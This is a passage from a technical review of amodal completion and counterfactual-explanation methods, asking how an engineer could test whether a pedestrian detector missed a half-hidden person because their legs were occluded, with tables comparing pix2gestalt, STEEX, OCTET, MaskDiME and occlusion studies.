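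All of these tests used Stable Diffusion, and even Yun and Yang's 2026 method uses a version from 2022, so the tests don't show how well a current general-purpose image editor would respond to "remove the parked car". A newer editor may well draw better legs, but the instruction is still ambiguous because a street with no car and a slightly different person would satisfy it. An engineer could check an editor by covering the legs of fully visible pedestrians, asking the editor to remove the cover, and comparing the results with the originals.

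### Pasting obstacles over whole objects

Photographs don't record what lies behind an occluder, so they can't directly teach a network to complete objects. The usual solution is to cover part of an object that is already whole. Ozguroglu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *pix2gestalt*, built 837,000 training pairs this way. A segmentation program picked out candidate objects, and a second program estimated depth. If an object was closer to the camera than its neighbours, they took it to be whole, pasted something over part of it and kept the original as the answer. They then retrained Stable Diffusion to turn the covered image, plus a mark on the visible part, into a picture of the whole object alone, so the user no longer has to work out where the hidden part lies.

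The method scored 82.9% on COCO-A without training on that collection, slightly above the 81.4% of an earlier method that had trained on its images. When Ozguroglu and colleagues drew three samples for each object and kept the best, the score rose to 87.1%, which shows that the samples differ noticeably. But choosing the best sample requires the object's true outline. An engineer working with real street images wouldn't have that outline and should expect a score closer to 82.9%.

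Even that figure overstates how well the hidden part is generated, because the score includes the visible part of the object. If a car hides a fifth of a person, a program that adds nothing scores 80%. Yun and Yang retested pix2gestalt by degree of occlusion and found an average of 85.9% for objects less than a fifth hidden, but 64.8% for those more than half hidden. The score also compares only outlines, which leave out colour, clothing and direction. The failures that Ozguroglu and colleagues show include a car completed so that it faces the wrong way and a doughnut box with no hand to hold it up.

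Liu and colleagues built a similar training set by placing 85,000 whole objects on blank canvases, two to eight at a time, to make 500,000 images. Leaving out the background scene should make the network less likely to generate extra objects. Their method scored 89.5% on COCO-A, compared with 87.6% for an older method, but this score pools the areas of all objects, so it isn't comparable with the averages above.

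They also report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower value means the two sets look more alike. Liu and colleagues reached 13.9, against 15.1 for the older method. FID measures only plausibility, because it doesn't compare each completion with the object it is supposed to show. A set of pedestrians completed with the wrong legs could therefore still score well.

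### Changing the background and trying again

Xu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion without changing its weights, and changed the object's surroundings instead. Their program finds everything in front of the object, then replaces the rest of the scene with plain grey. It starts to fill in the hidden area but stops partway, often around step 20 of 50, by which time the object's shape has usually emerged from the noise. It then cuts out the half-formed object, places it on a version of the original scene without the object or its occluders, and completes the remaining steps there. If something still blocks the object, the program repeats the procedure.

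Success was measured by asking online workers to judge completions of 100 objects in ordinary photographs. In half the cases, the thing in front belonged to the category that most often appears alongside the object, as with a cup and a hand.

| Method | Successes, ordinary occluders | Successes, frequent companions |
|---|---|---|
| Fill everything outside the visible part | 66% | 40% |
| Fill only the occluders, repeatedly | 90% | 72% |
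| The same, with the temporary grey background | 88% | 90% |

The grey background helped only with objects that often appear together in photographs. People and parked cars often do, so the street scene may well belong in the right-hand column.

The workers judged plausibility. To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues covered 3,000 whole objects with other objects and compared each completion with the original. On the easier cases, their method scored only slightly better than LaMa, an older inpainting program that tends to fill gaps with blurry patches of a similar colour (0.096 against 0.098 on one measure of perceived difference, where lower is better). Yet when workers chose the most complete and realistic result across a sample of easy and hard cases, they preferred the new method 91% of the time and LaMa 7%. A blurry patch can be close to the original on average without having the shape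 of the missing part, such as a leg. This matters for counterfactual explanations because a detector presumably responds to edges and shapes that a blur lacks.

The model was still less reliable for people. Some poses, such as that of a rider on a horse, strongly suggest contact with another object, and the model sometimes put an unwanted object back.

### Drawing the outline before the clothes

General-purpose methods include no explicit information about how a human body fits together. *Stable Diffusion-Based Approach for Human De-Occlusion* (Noh and Chang, 2025) adds some of this information by splitting the task into two parts.

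The first stage predicts the body's outline. A pose estimator locates 25 joints, including estimates for hidden ones. The method drops six points on the feet, which are often hidden or uncertain, and adds intermediate points along the limbs. Points that fall outside the visible body show where limbs probably continue behind the obstacle. A network predicts the complete outline from these points and from features of a diffusion model trained to recover body shape.

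The second stage fills in the appearance. A question-answering model describes the person's hair, pose and clothes from the photograph. pix2gestalt's network then draws the missing part using this description and the outline. A final adjustment makes the visible pixels match the photograph again.

Noh and Chang trained the outline network on 55,347 images of people with objects pasted over them. They then tested the method on 891 synthetic images and 56 real ones for which the complete person was available. On the real images, its outlines scored 93.5%, compared with 90.0% for pix2gestalt. On the hidden area alone, the scores were 65.1% and 54.8%. The knowledge of bodies helped, but even the better method got a substantial part of the hidden outline wrong.

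Appearance is harder to judge. Noh and Chang reported better colour and realism scores than pix2gestalt over the whole image, but those scores also reward a method for copying the visible half faithfully. A later comparison by the same pair, Noh and Chang (2026), in *PHAC*, separates the two. It uses the same 56 real images and measures squared colour error, multiplied here by 1,000, so lower is better:

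| Method | Visible part | Hidden part | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| pix2gestalt (2024) | 1.55 | 3.67 | 5.22 |
| Outline first, then appearance (2025) | 0.32 | 5.73 | 6.05 |
| Joints supplied by the user (2026) | 0.14 | 3.28 | 3.41 |

The 2025 method reproduced the visible body almost perfectly, but its error on the hidden part was more than half as large again as pix2gestalt's. A breakdown in the 2025 paper hints at the reason. The final adjustment improved the FID of the whole image from 9.9 to 8.3 while worsening that of the hidden region from 9.0 to 10.5. For someone who wants to know what a detector would make of the legs, the hidden column is the important one. (It has its own flaw, since a crisp leg in a slightly wrong place can incur a larger squared error than a blur.)

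Completion can still be useful to other software. In the 2025 paper, Noh and Chang gave 40 artificially covered images to a program that reconstructs clothed people in three dimensions. The average distance between the reconstructed and true surfaces was 21.5 with the covered images, 11.0 with the completed ones and 9.3 with the originals, so completion removed most of the error that the covering had added.

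### Telling the generator what to draw

Methods from 2025 and 2026 increasingly let a person or another model specify what the hidden part should contain. *SynergyAmodal* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that accepts written descriptions, and one example varies the clothing on a person's hidden lower body. An engineer could request jeans, then a long skirt, and run the detector on each completed image.

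Their training data contain real obstacles instead of pasted ones. A preliminary model completed the hidden objects, and three expert annotators spent about 200 hours correcting, rejecting and choosing among the results. This produced about 16,000 pairs. The final model therefore learned from generated completions that people found convincing, which may not match the objects' true appearance.

Li and colleagues scored 90.3% on COCO-A, against 85.8% for pix2gestalt, using the best of eight samples per object for both methods. They needed at least four samples to beat a rival that predicts a single outline. Their FID was 9.5, compared with 13.6 for pix2gestalt. They have no score against the true hidden pixels, because nobody knows what the hidden parts looked like. Their plain Stable Diffusion baseline scored 58.5%, whereas Ozguroglu and colleagues got 76.5% from a larger version with a different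 set-up. How far a method beats inpainting therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with.

Yun and Yang's method needs no training. A small multimodal model first decides whether the object is heavily occluded. If it is, a larger model, GPT-4o, proposes a tight, a medium and a loose box for the whole object and describes the missing part. Stable Diffusion draws the object in the tight box first, and if the drawing touches the edge, the program tries the next size. For objects more than half hidden, the method scored 75.1% on COCO-A, ten points above pix2gestalt. Adding the description left the outline score unchanged, so nearly all the benefit came from the boxes. The descriptions also reflect the language model's associations, and one mentioned a microphone that wasn't in the photograph.

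The size of the region a model is allowed to fill can limit how much of a hidden part it generates. *GraspHOI* restricts completion to a margin around the visible part, set to a quarter of the diagonal of the visible part's bounding box, up to 60 pixels. This may be enough for a cup behind a few fingers, but not for a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 150 tall who is visible only from the waist up. The margin would be 24 pixels, so the legs would stop above the knee.

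In *PHAC*, Noh and Chang give the user finer control. The user marks the missing joints, draws a box for the hidden part, or does both, and the model draws a body to match. A second model then blends the new part into the photograph without redrawing the visible body. On the 56 real images, the completed bodies' joints were on average 6.4 pixels from their true positions when the missing joints were marked. Without any marks, the error was 13.2 pixels, worse than pix2gestalt's 11.0. But the test used joints taken from the complete person. An engineer would have to guess them, and the accuracy of the completion would depend on the guess. The other test set has 40 images, but they all show the same person.

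Later video frames could show some of the parts a model would otherwise have to guess, but methods that fill in hidden parts across whole videos are less mature. According to *REVEAL* (2026), which proposes such a method, earlier ones lack the cues to recover severely hidden regions and to stay consistent over longer sequences.

### Does completion make an object easier to recognise?

Several groups have tested whether a classifier names an object more accurately after completion. They use CLIP, a model that matches images to written labels, and two collections of everyday objects. In the second, the obstacle splits the visible part into separate pieces. Yun and Yang report these shares of correct first answers:

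| Input to the classifier | Partly hidden | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part only | 34.0% | 21.1% |
| Completed by pix2gestalt | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Completed by repeated inpainting with a grey background | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Completed with a multimodal model's guidance | 45.1% | 40.0% |

This is probably the closest published result to the engineer's test, and it is encouraging because showing the hidden part often corrects a wrong answer. However, the last two methods put the object's category into the prompt. A generator given the word "bicycle" will tend to draw something that looks like a bicycle, so the classifier's correct answer may partly come from the prompt. pix2gestalt receives no category name, so its gain of nine or ten points is cleaner evidence. The engineer's test would have the same problem if the engineer typed "pedestrian" into the prompt and the detector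 then found one.

Naming an isolated object is also easier to set up than finding a person in a street, and none of these studies runs a pedestrian detector on its completions. Many completion methods return the object on a blank background, so to show the street without the car, the engineer would still have to remove the car, fill in the road and wall behind it, and put the completed person back. Liu and colleagues fill in such backgrounds with LaMa. Neither their method nor Li and colleagues' handles shadows properly, so the car's shadow might remain on the road after the car is removed. Pasting the completed person onto the original photograph is simpler, but it puts the legs in front of the car door, the impossible scene described earlier.

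### Why the legs may be too ordinary

If 95 in 100 people who look like this from the waist up are standing in trousers, a good generator should show that in about 95 of 100 completions. But the generator learned its proportions from a training set, and they may not match those of people on the street.

Suppose that one in 50 pedestrians on such streets uses crutches, but only one in 1,000 people in the training images does (both figures are invented). If the generator matched the proportions on the street, about 13% of batches of 100 completions would include no crutches. If it matched the proportions in the training images, about 90% of batches would include none, and the engineer would probably never see how the detector handles crutches.

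The way training data is collected makes some mismatch likely. Researchers need people whose whole bodies are visible so that they know the right answer, and such people are often posing or standing in the open. For *PHAC*, Noh and Chang made their training images from three-dimensional scans of 522 upright, centred subjects. They rotated and flipped the images for variety, but the subjects were still standing. Li and colleagues' annotators removed implausible results, which excludes bodies with three legs but may also exclude unusual real ones.

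The drawing procedure can narrow the range further. Many diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt and other conditions *c* on the noise estimate:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here ∅ means that the model receives no such information. Raising the scale *s* tends to give clearer images with less variety. Noh and Chang set it to 2 in *PHAC*, and Liu and colleagues used 9. Noh and Chang note that people often rerun a completion model until they like the result. This may add a bias of their own, because someone who discards every odd-looking pair of legs will end up with conventional ones.

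None of these studies compares the range of generated legs with the range of real ones, so the size of the bias is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from related programs that redraw a whole person in a new pose. Noh and Chang tested two that were trained on fashion photographs. One turned an older man into a white woman, and both tended to replace people's visible appearance with features typical of their training images. Completion methods have less room to do this because they start from the visible half of the body, but that half limits the possible jackets much more than the possible shoes.

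When Noh and Chang marked the joints, the hidden leg followed the pose but its length varied between samples. When they drew only a box, the pose varied too, and so did the texture of the hidden parts for a person about three-quarters hidden. Some of the variety is error, since pix2gestalt and the 2025 method sometimes added extra arms or legs. Differences between samples therefore don't show that the generator covers the real possibilities, or does so in the right proportions.

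A bias towards ordinary legs would probably make visible legs seem more helpful than they are, because detectors also learn mainly from people standing and walking. The engineer can counter this bias by requesting rarer versions directly, with a written prompt for a long skirt or marked joints for a crouch, and can then easily run the detector on each one. To decide how much weight each version deserves, the engineer needs other data, such as a count of pedestrians on similar streets.

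## Can an algorithm find the decisive change by itself?

Completing the hidden legs tests a suspicion the engineer already has. But the score may be low for a reason nobody thought of, such as a drainpipe on the wall behind the person's head. An algorithm can instead search without a suspicion, altering the photograph until the prediction changes. The engineer then examines what it altered.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues (2022), in *STEEX*, write Wachter and colleagues' objective in a slightly different form:

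$$\arg\min_{x}\;L_{\text{decision}}(M(x),y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(x^{I},x)$$

Here $x^I$ is the original photograph, *x* is a candidate replacement, *M* is the model and *y* is the target output. The decision loss still pulls the model's output towards *y*, and the distance loss penalises departures from the original. But λ now multiplies the distance loss, so raising λ keeps *x* closer to the original.

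For a missed pedestrian, the search would aim for a score above the detection threshold. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a similar search on tables of employee data to find a changed input for which the model's confidence passes a threshold the user picks. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 0.51 meets it as well as 0.95 does, so the distance term will tend to keep the search near the threshold.

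### Why a search over pixels finds noise

The simplest way to run the search is to treat every pixel value as adjustable. The algorithm computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each value, and moves every value slightly in the helpful direction. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, discuss a well-known one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. To raise a score *f*, it takes a step of size η:

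$$x'=x+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f(x)\big),\qquad f(x')-f(x)\approx\eta\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The sum has one term for every value in the image, so thousands of negligible changes can add up. A region of 60 by 150 pixels has 27,000 colour values. If the slopes averaged 0.00001 per brightness level (an invented figure), shifting each value by one level out of 256 would raise the score from 0.31 to about 0.58. The detector would then find the person, though the photograph would look the same.

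Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. It meets the objective very well, since the prediction has changed and the distance is tiny. Raising λ wouldn't help, because adding a visible pair of legs increases the distance far more than adding faint noise does.

### Searching among realistic pictures

The usual remedy is to search only among pictures that a generative model can draw. A generator *G* turns a fairly short list of numbers *z*, called a latent code, into an image, and the algorithm adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

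$$\arg\min_{z}\;L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),y)+\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z^{I},z)$$

The starting code $z^I$ produces a picture that closely matches the original photograph. Because the generator learned from real photographs, changing its code tends to change something visible, like the colour of a traffic light. Diffusion models can also make such changes. The program adds some noise to the photograph and then removes it, and at each step it uses the gradient of the model under study to shift the picture towards the desired answer.

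A realistic edit can still change a classifier's answer only because of a quirk in that network. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested for this by training a second classifier to imitate the first from different starting weights. They counted an edit as adversarial if it changed only the first classifier's answer. The table gives the share of successful edits that also changed the second classifier's answer. All four methods use a diffusion model, and the last column is for a classifier that had learned to associate a copyright tag in the corner with smiling.

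| Method | Smiling | Blond hair | Smiling, with copyright tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 91% | 64% | 12% |
| FastDiME | 78% | 52% | 15% |
| ACE | 98% | 80% | 56% |
| SCE (Bender and colleagues) | 93% | 98% | 100% |

Their method, SCE, follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which makes it less likely to exploit small irregularities. On synthetic pictures of a square against a plain background, removing the generative model cut the share from 96% to 41%. But this protection also makes the classifier's answer harder to change. SCE changed the smile classifier's answer for only 81% of the faces, compared with 99 or 100% for the other methods.

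If an edit found by search makes the model detect the missed pedestrian, the engineer should check what changed and run the edited image through a second model trained to imitate the first. If only the original model detects the pedestrian, the edit probably reveals little about the effect of the legs.

### How STEEX and OCTET encode a street

Early work on finding edits by search mostly used portraits with a single centred face. A street scene contains many objects, any of which might affect the decision, so a search needs some way to keep its edits readable.

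STEEX explains a classifier that predicts from a street photograph whether the car can move forward or should stop or slow down. A segmentation network first assigns each pixel to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. An encoder then summarises the appearance of each class in a separate code, and a generator redraws the street from the class map and the codes. STEEX searches for codes that change the classifier's prediction, adjusting them over 100 steps while keeping the map fixed. It succeeded more than 99.5% of the time.

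The user can also restrict the search to certain classes of object. In one example, the unrestricted search turned a traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead, leaving it unclear whether both changes were necessary. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, turning it green was enough to change the decision, even though a stopped car still blocked the way. When they allowed only the buildings to change, they found something an engineer probably would not think to test: green or red gleams on the facades could switch the decision to "move forward" or "stop".

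STEEX could not show the legs of the person behind the parked car. Its map labels the area where they would appear as car, and the map never changes. The search could change how the car looks, but all the cars in the picture share one code, so the others would change too.

Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, dropped the fixed map and described each scene with 40 ellipses, or "blobs". Five numbers give each blob's position, size, proportions and rotation, and a list of further numbers describes its style. The generator learned to associate blobs with parts of the scene without any labels. A blob whose size falls to zero or below disappears, so the search can add, move or remove objects. With φ for the geometry of blob *k*, ψ for its style and *q* marking the original photograph, the distance is

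$$L_{\text{dist}}=\sum_{k=1}^{40}\lVert\phi_k-\phi_k^{q}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{q}\rVert_1$$

Adding up absolute differences makes the search tend to change only a few blobs. Before searching, the program fits the blobs to the photograph by comparing the redrawn image with the original. It also compares the classifier's internal responses to the two images, because a poor redrawing could change the decision before any edit.

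Users can limit the search to chosen blobs, or to position or style alone. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not predict "stop". When Zemni and colleagues allowed only that car to change, the search moved it closer and made its brake lights more prominent, which changed the prediction to "stop". When they tried blobs that matched nothing in the photograph, the search added another vehicle with its brake lights on, and the classifier again predicted "stop". They describe this second result as unexpected and possibly worth investigating.

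OCTET comes closer to the pedestrian problem, since a user could let the search change only the parked car's blob by shrinking, moving or removing it. The generator would then draw something in the exposed area, but the objective doesn't require that content to match the visible half of the person. OCTET also works on images of only 512 by 256 pixels, so a distant pedestrian might be lost in the initial redrawing.

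### Confining the search to the car

Redrawing the whole picture can also slightly change areas outside the chosen region, Jacob and colleagues note, because the generator reproduces the photograph imperfectly. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues prevent these changes in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*. In their opening example, an earlier method altered a photograph of a jay until a classifier called it a bulbul. The edit changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so nobody could tell which change was responsible.

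They define a region-constrained counterfactual as a sample from

$$p\big(x\;\big|\;\arg\max_{y'}f(y'\mid x)=y,\;\;(1-R)\odot x=(1-R)\odot x^{*}\big)$$

The mask *R* is 1 where the picture may change and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first condition requires the classifier to give the new answer *y*, and the second keeps everything outside the region identical to the original, $x^*$. The program draws such samples by inpainting the region, guided by the classifier's gradient.

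This worked well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For zebras and sorrel horses, the method changed the classifier's answer in 94.7% of cases, with an FID of 8.0 (lower is more realistic). The most realistic earlier method changed it in 57.8% of cases, with an FID of 33.1. When users drew the regions by hand, the classifier relabelled a cat as a tiger if either its paws or its snout took on a tiger's colouring. In a picture of cucumbers, turning just one into a zucchini was enough to change the label.

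An engineer could mark the part of the car that hides the legs. This comes close to the original question, because the edit would leave the visible body, the background and the rest of the car untouched. But the filling would still come from a different distribution. In the notation used earlier, with *h* now standing for whatever fills the region:

$$\text{completing the legs: } h\sim p(h\mid v)\qquad\text{searching: } h\sim p\big(h\mid v,\;f(v,h)>\tau\big)$$

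In the earlier example, 40 of 100 plausible completions passed the threshold, so ordinary sampling gives a detection 40% of the time. A perfect search gives one every time, even if only one completion in 10,000 passes. It would fill the hidden area with legs that stand clearly apart and never with the long dark coat. Its success shows that at least one completion leads to a detection, but gives very little evidence about whether the model would detect the person if their actual legs were visible.

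Something other than legs might also raise the score, such as a second pedestrian in front of the car or a poster of a person on its door. Restricting the region controls where the change occurs, but the engineer still has to judge what appears there.

Another test by Sobieski and colleagues suggests that a flip can be weak evidence for a particular region. They randomly paired photographs with irregularly shaped masks covering 10 to 20% of the image. The search still changed the answer in 88 to 97% of cases, depending on the pair of animals. A search can therefore often succeed in a region that nobody had a reason to choose. Many of the masks probably overlapped the animal, though, so the result doesn't show that any patch of background will do. If a search in front of the hidden legs succeeds, the engineer should run it again on a patch of similar size elsewhere on the car.

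The engineer would also have to change the program's starting point to a blank region. In their best results, the program started from a partly noised version of the region's original content, which preserves some of that content's structure, and here that structure would be a car door's.

Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object to letting users choose what to change. If the user picks traffic lights but a smaller change to something else would have been enough, the result isn't the nearest counterfactual. Their method uses a heat map of the model's original decision to guide the search in driving scenes. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also use visual explanations to pick the region to change. This approach suits visible evidence, but for the half-hidden pedestrian, a heat map would probably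 direct the search to the visible head and shoulders.

### Smaller edits in less time

Newer methods update the region as the picture changes. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) builds on DiME, a diffusion method from 2022. Classifiers learn from clean images and handle noisy ones badly, so DiME ran a full denoising sequence at every step to give the classifier a clean image. According to Oueslati and colleagues, that took around 1,800 steps per image.

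MaskDiME estimates the clean picture in a single step, then computes the classifier's gradient and makes a mask of the pixels where the gradient is largest, usually the top 10%. The classifier guides the denoising inside this mask, while the program restores the original photograph outside it, with the appropriate amount of noise. A second, smaller mask determines which changes reach the clean picture. The program recalculates both masks at every denoising step.

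It ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME on 1,000 portraits, and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. The masks mattered as much as the shortcut. With strong guidance but no masks, the method changed every answer, but its images had an FID of 15.9, compared with 0.71 when masks were used.

Guo and colleagues also collected results for BDD100K, the street photographs that Jacob and colleagues used:

| Method | Answers changed | FID (lower is better) |
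|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5% | 58.8 |
| DiME | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| ACE | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 3.2 |

Methods score better in the FID column when they leave most of the picture unchanged, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, so an invisible adversarial change would score almost perfectly. ACE's lead therefore calls for some caution, especially since *Counter-DECEIVR* describes ACE's edits as close to adversarial perturbations that change the decision without revealing why.

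*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same university, is faster still. It keeps the picture at one noise level and refines it up to 15 times, stopping once the classifier assigns the target answer a probability of at least 0.85. It produced 1,000 edited portraits in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, though training its generator took 8.5 to 20.4 hours on four processors, depending on the collection. Its edits were also more selective. When it changed whether a person was smiling, an average of 1.7 facial attributes changed, compared with 2.8 for MaskDiME and 3.7 for DiME. Zeng and colleagues tested portraits and chest X-rays but no street scenes.

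Gradient masks could in principle pick out the car door, because they mark places where a small change would raise the score, even if the model did not originally rely on anything there. That is an advantage over a heat map of the original decision. However, the first faint traces of a leg may not raise the score, even if a complete leg would raise it considerably. A search that follows gradients might then sharpen the person's shoulders instead.

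A search can also fail when the decisive change was rare in the generator's training data. Oueslati and colleagues built a generator with switches for facial attributes and tried to add beards to women's faces, a combination that was rare in the training photographs. Their method changed the classifier's answer in 1.3% of cases and otherwise left the faces largely as they were, while an older method changed it in 75% by pasting on unconvincing hair. They interpret the low rate as a sign that their method stays faithful to the training data. For street scenes it could be a weakness, because a generator trained on few images of crutches may never add them, even if they would strongly affect the detector's output.

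### What the search would need for a detector

Almost all of these tests concern classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image.

| Method | Model explained | Images | What limits the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Classifiers | Streets, faces | Fixed map; user may choose classes |
| OCTET | Classifier; road segmentation model | Streets | User may choose blobs |
| SAFE | Classifier | Streets | Heat map |
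| Region-constrained search | Classifiers | ImageNet | Automatic region, object outline or user's drawing |
| SCE | Classifiers | Faces, tissue samples, synthetic squares | Penalty on changes; locks on earlier edits |
| MaskDiME | Classifiers | Streets, faces, ImageNet | Masks from gradients |
| FiRe | Classifiers | Faces, X-rays | Masks from gradients |
| *Counter-DECEIVR* | Classifiers of faked faces | Faces | Heat map |

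None of the eight was tested on a model that draws boxes around objects. The "deepfake detectors" in *Counter-DECEIVR* judge an entire picture. OCTET comes nearest, because Zemni and colleagues also used it to explain a model that colours in the drivable parts of a road. They kept their objective and replaced only the decision loss. They edited the model's output by hand, for example by adding a lane, and searched for a street image that would produce it. The results suggested that the model treats a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

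The same substitution should in principle work for a detector, but the new loss has to specify a box. If it only rewarded a high pedestrian score, the search could add a new person anywhere it was allowed to draw. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) uses a suitable measure, adapted from D-RISE, which combines a detection's class with how much it overlaps a chosen box.

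That study includes only people the detector found, and sets the measure to zero when the detector finds nothing of the right class. For a missed person, the search would therefore start at zero with no gradient to follow. The engineer could avoid this by using the proposals from before the threshold, which still include the box with a score of 0.31. Cases where the detector has no proposal near the person are harder.

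### Looking for a cause and testing one

When an algorithm searches for an edit that changes the model's answer, the share of changed answers measures how well the algorithm works. STEEX's 99.5% means that the search nearly always found some way to change the classifier's decision, but it doesn't measure how often a feature such as the traffic lights had been responsible for that decision. When the engineer specifies the edit instead, the percentage describes the model. If showing the legs gets 40 of 100 completions past the threshold, the engineer also learns from the 60 that fall short, and would learn something even if none passed.

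In several recent studies, researchers choose what to change in a scene before they know how the model will respond. *What Do They See?* (2026) examines driving models by inpainting one object at a time, producing 3,062 pairs of images from 210 recorded scenes. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) uses the CARLA simulator to create traffic scenes that differ in only one chosen feature.

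General-purpose editors make such tests easier to set up, but they sometimes change things the user didn't ask them to. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) gives written instructions to editors including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, then checks where the picture changed. A second program outlines the relevant object, and an edit passes only if it changes enough inside the outline and very little outside. A check like this would reject an edit that revealed the person's legs but also brightened their coat.

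A specified edit tests only what somebody thought to change, so a study of traffic lights and pedestrians would have missed the gleams on the buildings. An algorithm that searches for more than one answer can also find several separate influences on the same decision. SCE does this by preventing each new search from repeating earlier changes. For a photograph that a classifier had labelled as showing blond hair, SCE found that either darkening the hair or adding a beard changed the label, which suggests that the classifier had partly learned to recognise women.

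A failed search is harder to interpret. If the algorithm finds no filling of the car's region that gets the person detected, the hidden legs may not be why the detector missed the person, or the algorithm may have missed a filling that works. On Bender and colleagues' pictures of squares, ACE changed the classifier's answer in only 3.4% of cases, while SCE did so every time, so most of ACE's failures there came from its search missing changes that would have worked.

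The two kinds of edit work best in sequence. Suppose a search on the photograph of the parked car gets the person detected by lightening the wall behind their head, without changing the hidden area. This gives the engineer a hypothesis that nobody had proposed. Repeating the edit on this photograph would add no evidence, because the algorithm chose it for its effect there. The engineer could instead take a few hundred other photographs of half-hidden pedestrians, lighten the background by the same amount in one set of copies, show the legs in another, and compare how often each change leads to a detection.

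## Which hidden body parts cause pedestrian detectors to fail?

Most experiments on body parts start with fully visible pedestrians and cover part of them, so they don't need a generator to fill in what is hidden. Comparing the covered image with the original also shows how a detector responds when a person's real legs become visible.

### Covering people seen from a drone

In *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, Galdi and Giot tested a Cascade Mask R-CNN detector on drone video of university campuses. The detector had been trained on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs. Before each test, they covered one body part of every annotated person with that area's average colour. They located the parts by proportion, taking the top eighth of the person's box as the head and the bottom quarter as the legs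 (below the knee only). They counted only detections that scored above 0.3.

| Covered part | Average precision | Recall | People lost per 100 | False boxes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.51% | 57.38% | – | 6 |
| Head | 81.98% | 55.09% | 2.3 | 8 |
| Legs below the knee | 79.83% | 54.53% | 2.9 | 9 |
| Lower half | 68.37% | 49.74% | 7.6 | 12 |
| Upper half | 35.25% | 30.22% | 27.2 | 20 |

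(The last two columns follow from the recall and precision that Galdi and Giot report.)

Recall is the better guide here because it measures the share of people detected. The average precision figures are also puzzling. Average precision can't exceed the highest recall on its curve, so an average precision of 86.51% and a recall of 57.38% can't both describe the same set of boxes. Perhaps the average precision includes boxes that scored below 0.3.

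Covering the lower legs made little difference. The detector found about 57 of every 100 people with nothing covered and about 55 with their lower legs covered. Detection could have depended on the lower legs for more people than this net difference, because covering a body part occasionally produces a detection instead of preventing one.

The person behind the parked car is visible only from the waist up, so the lower-half test is a closer match. With the lower half covered, the detector missed about 50 of every 100 people. Restoring their real lower halves let it detect a net 7.6 of those 50, or 15%. This is one of the few estimates of how often showing someone's legs turns a miss into a detection, but it comes from one detector tested on aerial images, with people covered by patches of flat colour.

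Covering the upper half of the body caused the detector to miss nearly half of the people it had previously found. It may have detected some of them but drawn a box of the wrong size. A tight box around the visible half fails the usual overlap rule, so the person counts as missed and the box counts as a false detection. False detections rose by 14 per 100 people, so wrongly sized boxes could explain up to about half of the loss.

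Galdi and Giot's average heat map for uncovered people was hottest around the legs, even though covering the legs harmed detection far less than covering the upper body. When they covered the legs or the whole lower half, the upper body became hotter. The most likely explanation for this apparent conflict is that the detector responds strongly to visible legs but can usually detect a person from the torso and head without them. The legs are a much poorer substitute when the upper body is covered.

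### Hidden joints in 31 cities

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. It used 34,720 images from vehicle-mounted cameras in 31 European cities, part of a collection called EuroCity Persons. Annotators had marked 17 joints on each of 194,909 people and recorded which ones were hidden. For each joint, the study compared how often eight detectors missed people with that joint hidden and people with it visible:

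$$\text{gap}=\text{miss rate}_{\text{hidden}}-\text{miss rate}_{\text{visible}}$$

At a detection threshold of 0.25, the average gap was 21.1 percentage points for ankles, knees and hips. It was 12.2 points for wrists, elbows and shoulders, and 4.7 points for eyes, ears and nose.

All of these gaps were statistically significant, but with nearly 195,000 people even a trivial difference would be. The study therefore also reported Cohen's *h*, a measure of effect size that doesn't grow with the sample:

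$$h=2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{\text{miss rate}_{\text{hidden}}}-\arcsin\sqrt{\text{miss rate}_{\text{visible}}}\right)$$

The effect size averaged about 0.55 for ankles, 0.30 for shoulders and 0.10 for eyes, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The averages conceal large differences between detectors. These are the results for the left side of the body at the same threshold:

| Detector | Overall miss rate | Gap, ankle | Gap, hip | Gap, shoulder |
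|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6% | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| F2DNet | 11.4% | 11.7 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| YOLOv12-S, general-purpose | 19.8% | 32.7 | 25.8 | 14.7 |
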